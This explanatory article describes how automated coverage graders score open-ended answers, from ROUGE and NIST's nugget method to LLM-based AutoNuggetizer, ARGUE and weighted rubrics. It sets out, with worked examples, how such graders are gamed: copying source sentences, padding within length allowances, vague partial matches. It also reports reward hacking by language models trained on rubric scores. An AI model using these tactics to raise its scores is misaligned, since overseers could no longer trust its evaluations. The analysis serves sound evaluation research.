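# How automated graders that reward content coverage can be gamed

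## What a coverage grader measures and what it stands for

Software can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key. Open-ended answers, such as explanations, essays and recommendations, need a more elaborate method. In one common method, a person or a program lists the facts or points a good answer should contain, and the grader counts how many of them appear. An automated grader whose score rises with this count is a *coverage grader*.

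Researchers use coverage graders to compare question-answering systems and to test large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers also use them in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring answers. Both groups use the count of listed items an answer covers as a measure of its quality. Better answers often have higher counts, but a writer or a model in training can also raise the count by copying the source, padding the answer or learning the list in advance, without making the answer better.

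### Why people count facts

Open-ended answers are hard to mark by machine because there is no single right one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) deals with medicine, where two correct answers may differ in wording, detail, order and terminology, and one answer may mix correct statements with wrong ones. A program that looks for a fixed string fails on such answers. Human markers cope better, though *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) describes their judgements as reliable but slow and costly.

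Human markers also disagree. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), Ellen Voorhees reported a pilot study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two assessors per question marked eight sets of machine-written answers to 25 questions, such as "What is mold?", from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation. Both sets of marks put the same two systems at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order in between differed, and one system came third on one set and fifth on the other. Voorhees then had each assessor list facts for the question and tick off those that each response contained. Scores from these lists, combined with a penalty for length, gave nearly the same ranking whoever did the assessing, and only two systems with almost equal scores changed places. This small pilot began the line of work that led to most coverage graders.

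Counting also takes little work, at least once the list exists. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated Voorhees's method in *The Great Nugget Recall*. NIST assessors needed about 2.5 hours to write a list for one topic by hand and about an hour to edit a machine's draft. They got through 56 topics, while the fully automatic version covered all 301.

The evidence on repeatability comes from a related kind of grader. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two inexpensive language models answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers three times, using the official marking guidance. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 per cent of the variance in scores, while the choice of grading model explained 0.2 per cent. On twelve of the questions, Lin then removed the detailed criteria but left the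 official answer, and the graders agreed as well as before. When Lin removed the official answer too, the intraclass correlation (the share of score variance that reflects real differences between answers, where 1 means that the graders are interchangeable) fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and scores drifted upwards. The graders' agreement seems to come mostly from having a fixed text to compare answers against. No human marked these answers, though, and Lin points out that graders can agree and all be wrong. The only outside check was at the two ends of the scale, where blank sheets received zero every time and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks.

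The last attraction is that anyone can inspect the result. A single overall mark gives little insight into why an answer succeeded or failed, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason evaluators of language models moved to explicit criteria. *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that teachers, too, must be able to see why a system gave a score and to intervene when it looks wrong. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* advises people to stop asking a model whether an answer is good. Instead, they should break quality into pieces of information that they can define and verify, and leave only the matching to the model.

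### From source to score

The procedure has three steps.

1. **Draw up the list.** An assessor or a program reads the source, or a pool of relevant documents, and writes down the facts that a good answer should contain. Each is a *listed fact*; the research literature often calls it a nugget.
2. **Match the answer against the list.** For every listed fact, a person, program or model decides whether the answer contains it. The program or model that does this is the *matcher*.
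3. **Add up the matches.** The total, usually divided by the length of the list, becomes the score.

In Pradeep and colleagues' system, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the passages relevant to the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade" in turn and repeatedly revised a list of at most thirty facts, each no longer than twelve words. The system kept the twenty most important, including that African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans and that they waged wars to capture more. GPT-4o then compared the list with an answer to the query and found the sale of slaves in it, but not the wars. The matching is based on meaning, so an answer can get credit for a fact without using any of the words in the list entry.

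A listed fact can be a question paired with an answer instead of a statement. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on generating fact lists by machine, uses pairs such as "What did African rulers receive for slaves?" with "firearms" as one answer. This format separates what the reader wants to know from the content that satisfies it, which helps when several answers are valid. Many other graders use a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for one question, and the matcher marks each criterion as met or not met. Scoring methods also differ in how they weight facts and treat partial matches.

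### The water-shortage example

The following case is invented. A newspaper article of 20 sentences describes a water shortage in a town, and a grader has drawn ten listed facts from it:

1. The reservoir stood at 31 per cent of capacity in July.
2. Winter rainfall was 40 per cent below average.
3. The town's population grew by 12 per cent in five years.
4. Leaking pipes lose a quarter of the treated water.
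5. A ban on garden watering and car washing began on 1 August.
6. Breaking the ban carries a fine of 200 dollars.
7. One of the town's two wells closed in the spring.
8. Repairing the mains would cost 3 million dollars.
9. A pipeline from the next town would cost 9 million dollars.
10. Household water use fell by 15 per cent in the first month of the ban.

The question is "Why did the town restrict water use, and what should it do next?" Answer A reads:

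> The town restricted water use because its reservoir had fallen to 31 per cent of capacity by July. The previous winter had brought 40 per cent less rain than usual. Leaks made the shortage worse, since a quarter of the treated water never reaches a tap. The town should therefore repair its mains, at 3 million dollars, before it considers a 9 million dollar pipeline from the next town. It should keep the restrictions until the repairs are done, because household use fell 15 per cent in the first month.

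*Recall* is the share of the listed facts that the answer contains. Answer A contains facts 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 and 10, so its recall is 6/10 = 0.6.

A system that returned the entire document collection would get perfect recall on every question, as Voorhees noted at the outset. Graders therefore often add *precision*, the share of the answer that carries listed facts. In principle this would be the number of listed facts in the answer divided by the number of all facts in it, but nobody has a good way to count all the facts. NIST's assessors tried and found it unworkable, since even a short phrase about an actor starring in a television remake may hold one fact or five. So graders use a substitute, such as the length of the answer or its sentences. Sentence precision is the share of sentences that carry at least one listed fact. All five sentences of Answer A do, so its sentence precision is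 5/5 = 1.0.

The usual way to combine the two is *F1*, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1.0 × 0.6 / (1.0 + 0.6) = 0.75

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers than the ordinary average does (0.8 here), so perfect precision cannot make up for very low recall, or the reverse.

### What the count leaves out

Coverage is one of several qualities that make an answer good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality as things that matter in open-ended answers on medicine and science. Of these, a fact count directly measures only completeness. Readers also want an answer to be brief and to pick out what matters, and an examiner wants evidence that the writer understands the subject.

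Answer A has all of these qualities. The table below shows the scores that result from spoiling them one at a time, if the matcher makes no mistakes.

| Quality | Change to Answer A | Recall | Sentence precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The first sentence also claims, falsely, that someone had poisoned the reservoir | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | A sixth sentence describes the town's summer festival | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
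| Selection | The first sentence gives the fine for breaking the ban and omits the reservoir level | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | The fourth sentence gives both prices and recommends the pipeline because it costs more | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Brevity | Three more sentences repeat the reservoir level in other words | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Understanding | The writer took all five sentences from someone else's answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

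Recall never changes. Mentioning the festival lowers precision to 0.83, but only because the festival has its own sentence. Precision would not fall if the same sentence also mentioned the rainfall. The poisoning claim would also have lowered precision to 0.83 if it had its own sentence, so the measure penalizes a dangerous falsehood and a harmless digression equally.

Designers noticed the selection gap first. A plain count gives the reservoir level and the size of the fine the same weight, although an answer without the reservoir level fails to explain the restrictions. Voorhees had assessors mark some facts as vital, meaning that a good answer must contain them. According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), later researchers turned that label into a graded scale by pooling the opinions of several assessors. Such weights help with selection but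 not with the other rows of the table. Truth, reasoning and brevity need their own criteria, without which a grader has no reason to check them. Chen and colleagues report this as a general hazard of rubrics, because a list of what the grader should attend to also lets it ignore everything else.

Whether a missing quality matters depends on how the answer is used. Someone reading to learn about the water shortage does not care who first wrote the sentences, but a teacher does, because the teacher is trying to infer what the student knows.

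### Proxies and gaming

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the school test as their standard example, where the score stands in for learning because nobody can observe learning directly. Recall is likewise a proxy for the quality of an answer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be real beforehand, but it depends on the conditions under which people observed it.

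*Gaming* means raising the score without raising quality in proportion, whether or not anyone intends it. Researchers who train AI models usually call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a shift towards outputs that maximise the proxy at the expense of the true objective.

Not every attempt to raise a score is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a student who can put in only so much effort and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both scores and helps the student learn, which is what the teacher cares about. Cheating on the test raises the test score and looking up answers online raises the homework score, but neither teaches the student anything. The teacher cannot tell from the scores how the student earned them.

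*Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices* (Popham, 1991) proposes that no test preparation should increase students' scores without also increasing their mastery of the content that the test covers. Popham judges that practising on past papers and drilling students only in the test's format break this rule, while teaching the same content in varied formats and giving a short lesson on how to take tests do not. When he put these cases to 172 teachers, administrators and school board members, between 52 and 83 per cent of each group approved of the single-format drilling. The rule is clear enough, but people disagree about how to apply it because they have to guess what students will learn.

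The same rule applies to coverage graders, with quality in place of mastery. Suppose the town's question states that an answer must give the cost of any measure it recommends. A writer who looks up the price of repairing the mains and weighs it against the alternative is working towards that criterion, and the answer improves along with the score. Now suppose the writer of Answer A adds a sixth sentence: "The ban began on 1 August and carries a fine of 200 dollars." Both facts are true and on the list. Recall rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and F1 from 0.75 to 0.89, but the reader learns hardly anything more about why the town acted or what it should do. The sentence isn't dishonest, but adding it counts as gaming because the score rises much more than the answer improves.

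The definition leaves out intent because training can produce the same effect without anyone planning it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained language models on rubric scores and found that the gains were mostly in completeness, while correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined.

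## How answers are matched to facts and turned into a score

Early coverage graders counted the words an answer shared with a reference text, and later ones had people look for listed facts. In 2025 and 2026, language models did most of the matching. They checked answers against a list of facts, sentence by sentence in a long report, or against a weighted rubric. The older methods matter here mainly because the newer ones reuse parts of their formulas.

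### Shared words

The best-known word-matching grader is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). Chin-Yew Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced it as a package of measures for machine-written summaries. The program compares a summary with reference summaries that people wrote, and counts the units that both contain. In the version called ROUGE-N, the unit is a run of n consecutive words, or n-gram:

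recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the summary

The F-measure combines the two, and with equal weights it is the F1 of the previous section.

Suppose a reference summary of the water-shortage article contains the sentence "The reservoir stood at 31 per cent of capacity in July". The sentence "In July the reservoir was less than a third full" is also true, but it shares only four of the reference's eleven words, so its single-word recall is 4/11 = 0.36. The sentence "The reservoir stood at 91 per cent of capacity in July" is false but scores 10/11 = 0.91. Counting pairs of consecutive words doesn't narrow the gap, since the true sentence then scores 0.2 and the false one 0.8. Because ROUGE measures word overlap rather than meaning, a false sentence that reuses the reference's wording can outscore an accurate paraphrase.

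Researchers adopted ROUGE because it was automatic and agreed fairly well with human judgements. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy tried BLEU, a machine translation measure, on summaries in 2003. They found that recall on single words followed the judgements of NIST's summary assessors more closely than the full BLEU score did, and ROUGE grew out of that result. Researchers later used it on long answers too. Summary Street, a classroom program of the same period, used a statistical measure of similarity in meaning instead of shared words.

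### Facts that people list and match

People can recognize a paraphrase, but they disagree about what a summary should contain. In NIST's early evaluations, an assessor split one human summary into clauses and judged how much of each clause the machine's summary expressed. Mayfield and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis which found that people wrote markedly different summaries of the same material and that assessors disagreed about coverage.

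Nenkova and Passonneau's Pyramid method, also from 2004, uses the differences between writers to decide how much each piece of content counts. Several people summarize the same source, and an analyst groups clauses that mean roughly the same thing into content units. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that express it. In one example, four summaries reported that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit had a weight of 4. Three of them dated the indictment to 1991, so the date had a weight of 3.

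Pyramid score = total weight of the units in the summary / highest total weight possible with that many units

If four people summarized the water-shortage article, all four might mention the reservoir, three the leaks and one the fine. A summary with the reservoir and the fine would score (4 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 0.71. A unit in none of the human summaries has a weight of zero but still counts towards the number of units, so it lowers the score by the same amount whether it is true or false.

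NIST's 2003 method needed no reference summaries. It was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations that NIST runs. Besides the vital facts that a good answer must contain, the assessors' lists held merely acceptable ones, which later papers call *okay*. The score used both kinds of fact:

recall = vital facts in the answer / vital facts on the list

allowance = 100 characters × (vital and okay facts in the answer)

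precision = 1 if the answer fits within the allowance, otherwise allowance / length

F = 26 × precision × recall / (25 × precision + recall)

The numbers 25 and 26 come from treating recall as five times as important as precision. Suppose an assessor marks the reservoir level, the low rainfall, the leaks, the closed well and the cost of the repairs as vital for the town's question. Answer A contains four of these five, so its recall is 0.8. It also has two okay facts, which add nothing to recall but bring its allowance to 600 characters. It uses 417, not counting spaces, so its precision is 1 and its F is 0.81. An okay fact therefore only offsets its own length. The formula has no term for errors, so a false claim does not lower the score if it fits within the allowance.

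### Lists that a language model writes and matches

Pradeep and colleagues automated the 2003 method with AutoNuggetizer, which uses GPT-4o for both jobs. They built it for TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. GPT-4o drafts the list of facts from passages that NIST assessors, or a program called UMBRELA, have judged relevant to the question. Given a separate prompt, it labels each fact vital or okay. A third prompt gives it an answer with up to ten facts at a time, and it judges whether the answer supports each fact fully, partially or not at all.

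Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define six scores from these labels. A score can cover all the facts, only the vital ones, or all of them with okay facts at half weight. Each of these has an ordinary version, in which a partial match earns 0.5, and a strict version, in which it earns nothing. The main score is Vital Strict:

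Vital Strict = vital facts fully supported / vital facts on the list

In the paper's example, an answer about African rulers and the slave trade is graded against a list of nine vital and six okay facts. GPT-4o found four of the vital facts fully supported, three partially supported and two missing. The Vital Strict score counts only full support, so it is 4/9 = 0.44. If partial matches earn half credit, the score is 5.5/9 = 0.61.

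All six scores are forms of recall, so they do not test whether the rest of the answer is true. The 2024 paper states that it does not consider invented content. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisers' separate check, which compares each sentence with the document it cites. The 2025 questions were longer, at two or three sentences each. Language models split each question into at most ten subtopics, human annotators reviewed the result, and the organisers then mapped the listed facts to the subtopics.

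### Reports graded sentence by sentence

ARGUE, the framework that Mayfield and colleagues proposed, builds the citation check into the score. It is for long reports in which a system answers a detailed request from a fixed collection of documents. An assessor writes the listed facts as questions with acceptable answers, and links each answer to the documents that contain it. A person or model then takes the report one sentence at a time and works through a flowchart of eight yes/no questions, such as whether the sentence has a citation and whether the cited document supports it. There are three possible results for a sentence:

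- It earns credit if it answers a listed question and the document it cites supports it.
- It loses credit if the cited document does not support it, or if it makes a new claim that needs a citation and has none.
- It drops out of the calculation if it needs no citation, or if it has a sound citation but contains no listed fact.

Mayfield and colleagues illustrate this with a 16-sentence report on how the films *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each became the highest-grossing film. Eleven sentences were left out of the precision calculation, five earned credit and none were penalized, so precision was 5/5 = 1.0. Three of the five credited sentences gave the same fact, the re-release of *Avatar* in China. Recall counts a fact only once, so the report covered three of the five listed questions, for a recall of 0.6.

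*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that asks a language model the yes/no questions and reports recall, sentence precision and their F1. Sentence precision here means the share of sentences supported by all of their citations. In the water-shortage example, it meant the share of sentences that contain a listed fact.

ARGUE does not prescribe particular measures, and its designers recommend only precision and recall. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, report four measures from Auto-ARGUE's judgements:

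- nugget recall = listed facts covered / facts on the list
- nugget density = listed facts covered / sentences in the report
- relevant sentences = sentences with a listed fact / all sentences
- citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Suppose each of the five sentences in Answer A has one citation that supports it. The answer's nugget recall is 0.6, its nugget density is 6/5 = 1.2, and its scores for relevant sentences and citation support are both 1.0. Adding a sentence about the summer festival, with a citation to an article that doesn't mention it, leaves recall at 0.6 but lowers density to 6/6 = 1.0 and the other two scores to 5/6 = 0.83.

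ARGUE's weak point is that it checks a sentence only against its source. Mayfield and colleagues assume the documents are truthful and leave originality checks to other tools, so a system earns full credit for a sentence it copies and cites correctly.

The TREC 2025 RAGTIME track used the framework to evaluate English reports that systems wrote from Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian news (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). NIST assessors wrote the lists and did most of the grading of the short reports, while Auto-ARGUE graded the long ones.

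### Weighted rubrics

Developers who train models on open-ended tasks often use a rubric, whose criteria can cover more than facts. Mahmoud and colleagues give the usual formula, in which criteria with positive weights describe what an answer should do and those with negative weights describe faults.

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

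The minus signs do not count in the sums, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A small rubric for the town's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the low reservoir as a reason for the restrictions | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Gives the cost of the measure it recommends | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Mentions the closed well | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Gives a cause that the article does not support | −4 | Avoided | 4 |

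Answer A scores 12/14 = 0.86. If it also claimed that someone had poisoned the reservoir, it would lose the last 4 points and score 8/14 = 0.57. A rubric is therefore the only method here that can penalize a serious falsehood more than a digression. However, a blank page would score 4/14 = 0.29, because it doesn't make the false claim either.

The first three rows are *presence criteria*, which an answer meets by including something. The last row works as an *absence criterion*, because an answer earns the points by avoiding a fault. The formula allows for both, but whoever writes the rubric must anticipate the faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training data, every weight was positive, so a fault could lower the score only if a positive criterion required its absence.

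### Whether extra text costs anything

How easily people or models can game these graders depends largely on how much extra text lowers the score, how much credit partial matches earn, and who writes the fact list.

If extra text isn't penalized, a writer can include anything that might be on the list. AutoNuggetizer's formulas contain no term for length, so the only restraint is TREC's 400-word limit. In the 2024 results, longer answers tended to score higher, although scores varied a good deal among answers of the same length.

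The 2003 formula penalized length only slightly. If the writer of Answer A padded it to 1,200 characters, twice its allowance, without adding a listed fact, its precision would drop from 1 to 0.5. Its F would fall only from 0.81 to 0.78, because the formula weights recall much more heavily than precision.

In ARGUE, Mayfield and colleagues recommend that graders not penalize extra sentences with sound citations, because they regard a fact list as one assessor's opinion about what matters. Another reader might well have listed a fact that this assessor left out. Mayfield and colleagues also suggest length limits to discourage systems from adding sentences in the hope of a match. Most of the systems in the RAGTIME evaluation exceeded their limits, and the organisers shortened the reports before grading.

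Auto-ARGUE's version of sentence precision can even reward irrelevant text. A report with sound support for four of its five sentences has a precision of 0.80. Adding a correctly cited sentence about the festival raises precision to 5/6 = 0.83, and F1 rises with it. The scores for nugget density and relevant sentences would both fall, but F1 includes neither. With a rubric, extra text lowers the score only if a criterion covers length, relevance or the particular mistake that the text introduces.

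### Whether partial matches earn credit

Under AutoNuggetizer's ordinary scores, an answer that partially supports ten facts earns as much as one that fully states five of them. A writer can exploit this by touching on many subjects vaguely. The strict versions give no credit for partial support, but they depend on where the matcher draws the line between partial and full. When GPT-4o and NIST's assessors marked the same answers against the same lists, GPT-4o chose the partial label in 18 to 19 per cent of its decisions and the assessors in 4 to 7 per cent. For example, the slave-trade answer mentions "guns" among the goods that rulers received. GPT-4o called this partial support for a listed fact about firearms, while an assessor gave full credit for a similar fact.

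Yes/no graders have the same problem in another form. A question in Auto-ARGUE may have several acceptable answers, and the list-writer decides whether a report must give all of them or only one. In RAGTIME, any one answer earned full credit. The organisers were stricter about citations. They counted a sentence as supported only if each cited document backed all of it, because they could not tell which part a partly supportive document left unsupported. A listed fact counted as covered only if it appeared in a supported sentence.

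A matcher that can only answer yes or no may also give full credit for a partial match. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from four training runs in which the matcher accepted a criterion and three stronger models all rejected it. In 36 per cent of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. If the matcher makes this error on the criterion "gives the cost of the repairs and of the pipeline", an answer with only one of the costs gets all the points.

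### Who wrote the fact list

In Pradeep and colleagues' 2025 comparison, GPT-4o's lists had about 18 facts per question, while lists that assessors wrote or edited had about 14. Assessors also called fewer facts vital, about 60 per cent against 66 to 70 per cent for GPT-4o on the same questions. The 2024 paper prints both kinds of list for the slave-trade question. The assessors worked from GPT-4o's draft, without seeing its importance labels, and changed it considerably:

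| Fact about African rulers | GPT-4o's list | List after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| They sold war captives, criminals and debtors | One vital fact | Three okay facts |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | Okay |
| They formed alliances with European traders | Okay | Vital |
| They transported captives to coastal slave forts | Okay | Vital |
| Their complicity was essential for the trade's scale | Vital | Absent |

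GPT-4o was also inconsistent. It labelled the fact about coastal forts "okay" when assessors had chosen the passages it worked from, and "vital" when UMBRELA had chosen them.

These differences can change a score a lot. The answer that scored 4/9 = 0.44 with GPT-4o's list and matching had a Vital Strict score of only 1/6 = 0.17 when an assessor matched it against the edited list, because the assessor found just one of the six vital facts in it. Part of the gap came from the matching, since GPT-4o found the coastal forts in the answer and the assessor did not. This is a single answer, and the two methods rank systems in much the same order over many questions, but it shows that a score on one question may mean little by itself.

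Models also match human lists of facts more closely when they can read a reference answer. In *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?*, Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman (2025) had people extract 498 facts from 40 reference answers and asked 17 models to do the same. For a question about mutations in the gene RUNX2, the human list had "Cause (runx2 mutation, extra teeth)" and the model Llama 3.3 had "Runx2 mutation can lead to extra teeth". Given the reference answer and one worked example, Llama 3.3 reached an F1 of 76 per cent against the human lists. No model got beyond about 35 per cent from the question alone. That figure is low partly because each question had only one reference answer, so a sensible fact from outside it counted as a mismatch.

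Models can also write much longer lists of questions than people do. In a trial run for RAGTIME, language models turned the passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146.1 questions per request. For the main evaluation, assessors wrote the questions and averaged 16.0. The requests were different, but a gap that large suggests the models mostly converted whatever was highlighted into questions, while the assessors were more selective. A report of 2,000 characters cannot answer 146 questions, so grading against the longer list would reward systems for packing in as many small facts as possible.

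Who writes the list also affects how well a system can guess it. Mayfield and colleagues insist that people write it, to avoid the circularity that arises when the same model helps produce both the answers and the standard for grading them. Dietz and colleagues built Crucible to exploit Auto-ARGUE, and they chose a collection with entirely human-written lists for it because a competent system can reproduce or approximate facts that came from a language model. Human-written lists are expensive, though, and *DoGMaTiQ* points out that Auto-ARGUE's published results depended on them and were therefore only partly automatic.

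## Copying the source

The facts on a grader's list usually come from a source document, so the document has a sentence stating each one. An answer that copies that sentence contains the fact, and any matcher will find it, whether it compares words, compares meanings, or is a language model. Paraphrasing is riskier because the matcher may miss the fact or count it as only a partial match.

### Two pasted answers

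Suppose two more people answer the question "Why did the town restrict water use, and what should it do next?" Answer B pastes all 20 sentences of the newspaper article. Ten of them carry one listed fact each, so its recall is 10/10 = 1.0 and its sentence precision is 10/20 = 0.5:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1.0 / (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.67

This is below Answer A's 0.75. Answer C pastes only the ten sentences that contain a listed fact, and its recall, precision and F1 are all 1.0. But it doesn't recommend either the repairs or the pipeline to the town, and only gives what each would cost.

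The table adds three scores from the previous section. It assumes that the article's sentences average 16 words and 80 characters, not counting spaces, and that every sentence in the three answers cites the article.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sentence precision (share of sentences with a listed fact) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
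| F in NIST's 2003 formula | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| F1 in Auto-ARGUE | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nugget density | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Sentence precision penalizes Answer B because half of its sentences contain no listed fact. NIST's formula lowers its score only slightly. The formula allows 1,000 characters for ten facts and Answer B uses 1,600, so its precision is 0.625, but its F is still 0.98. Auto-ARGUE gives Answer B a perfect score, because an article always supports its own sentences. AutoNuggetizer would also give it a perfect score, since Pradeep and colleagues score only recall. At 320 words, Answer B is also within TREC's 400-word limit.

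Only nugget density ranks Answer A above Answer C, because Answer A states two prices in one sentence. Someone who pasted source sentences containing two facts each could game that metric.

Under the rubric from the previous section, Answer C's score depends on how strict the matcher is. Answer C earns 6 of the 14 points for mentioning the closed well and making no false claim about the cause. A strict matcher awards nothing more, because Answer C never links the low reservoir to the restrictions and never recommends the measures whose costs it gives. Its score is then 0.43, half of Answer A's 0.86. A loose matcher that accepts any mention of the reservoir and the costs would award all 14 points.

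A precision or length penalty therefore catches people who paste everything but misses those who paste only the content the grader rewards. A tight length limit helps a little. If answers could have only five sentences, Answer C would keep five facts and its F1 would fall to 0.67. Answer A would be unaffected, because it fits six facts into five sentences.

### Copying in the classroom

Schools encountered this problem in the 1990s. The book chapter *Evolving a Learning Environment* describes a program called State the Essence, which researchers at the University of Colorado began building in 1996 with two middle-school teachers. Sixth-grade students summarized texts on subjects such as energy sources and the Aztecs. The program showed them which sections of the text they had covered, so they could revise their summaries before handing them in.

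The program used latent semantic analysis (LSA), a statistical method that represents each word as a point in a space of about 300 dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. A text's position is the average of its words' positions, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their positions, so identical texts score 1.0.

At first the researchers compared each student's draft with summaries that adults had written. Writing between a dozen and two dozen section summaries for every new text took too much time, so they began comparing drafts with the sections of the original text instead. If the cosine for a section fell below a threshold, the program prompted the student to work on that section. After this change, a student who pasted the original text was submitting the same text that the program used for comparison.

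The chapter calls copying the whole text "a winning strategy for topic coverage", but the copy would be too long, so the student would then have to cut details. Students could also copy the topic sentence of each section or paragraph, which is close to what Answer C does. The researchers found that students were curious about how the program worked. Many of the sixth-graders experimented with ways to fool it, as did a class of undergraduates who tried it later.

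Length limits were the main defence against copying. Kintsch, Steinhart and colleagues (2000), in *Developing Summarization Skills through the Use of LSA-Based Feedback*, report that teachers capped summaries at about a quarter of the source's length "to avoid extensive copying". In the early trials, students had between 100 and 300 words to summarize texts of about 800 to 1,450 words, so they could not paste in a whole text. Students were frustrated when they cut a passage to meet the limit and their score dropped sharply.

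The early scores were also too high. The researchers wanted students to be able to reach 100 points, but this often made a high score too easy, and small changes to a summary could cause large jumps. Many students raised their scores in the easiest way they could find. Some stopped revising once they were close to 100 and were upset when teachers gave them poor grades for organisation and style. Kintsch and colleagues attribute part of the inflation to using a single threshold for texts of unequal difficulty, so the high scores do not show how much students copied.

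The program's agreement with teachers varied. On 50 summaries about the Incas and Aztecs, its cosines correlated with a teacher's grades at 0.64, while two human graders' scores correlated at 0.69. On summaries about energy, the average correlation was 0.88 for four texts but 0.32 for the other six.

In 1999 the researchers renamed the program Summary Street and replaced the overall score with a bar for each section. Fifty-two students then summarized one text about the heart and one about the lungs, using Summary Street for one and a word processor for the other. Teachers graded the summaries without knowing which tool the student had used. Summaries of the lung text, which was harder, earned significantly higher grades when written with Summary Street. There was no difference on the heart text or on a later test of what students had learned. Coverage feedback with a length limit seems to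 have improved some of the summaries without measurably improving students' knowledge of the subject.

The researchers considered flagging any sentence whose cosine with a source sentence is close to 1.0, since it was probably copied. An early version of the program adjusted the score for plagiarism, but the chapter still lists plagiarism flagging as an unsolved problem, partly because it is hard to say where copying begins. A student writing about the heart has to use the article's medical terms, and even picking out a topic sentence takes some skill. The chapter suggests that the program flag doubtful passages and leave the decision to the teacher.

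### Pasted text and the older graders

Researchers later tested automatic graders by submitting copied text. Most tests involved word-matching programs or similarity measures that language models have since largely replaced, so the tests are now mainly of historical interest.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, studied ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Researchers were scoring systems on it with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Krishna and colleagues tested two worthless answers to each question. Repeating the question five times scored 16.9 on the test set, and giving the answer to a random question from the training data scored 15.5. A real system called RAG scored 14.1, and another that combined a language model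 with document search scored 17.4.

ROUGE-L also ranked good answers below worse ones. On the validation set, Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet volunteers who compared the system's answers with human ones preferred the human answer in 68 per cent of cases and the system's in 14 per cent. ROUGE-L could not distinguish answers from non-answers on this kind of question, partly because good answers to the same open question share few words.

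He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested copying from the source directly. For summarization, they took 100 news articles, each with an original summary and ten more that people had written. They scored the original summary against the other ten, then submitted the full article in its place. A metric failed if the article scored at least as well as the summary. Higher numbers are better throughout the table:

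| Metric | Human summary | Copied article |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| BARTScore, faithfulness | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| UniEval, relevance | 0.781 | 0.869 |
| UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |

BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context. Its recall rose because a whole article contains nearly everything that a summary of it does, but its precision fell sharply because the article also contains much more. The F-measure, which combines the two, fell as well, and that was enough to detect the copy, as it is for Answer B.

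BARTScore's faithfulness version measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary, given the article. It averages over the length of the text, so a very long answer is not at a disadvantage. When He et al. removed the averaging, the copied article's score dropped below the summary's, but they warn that this version would favour summaries that are too short.

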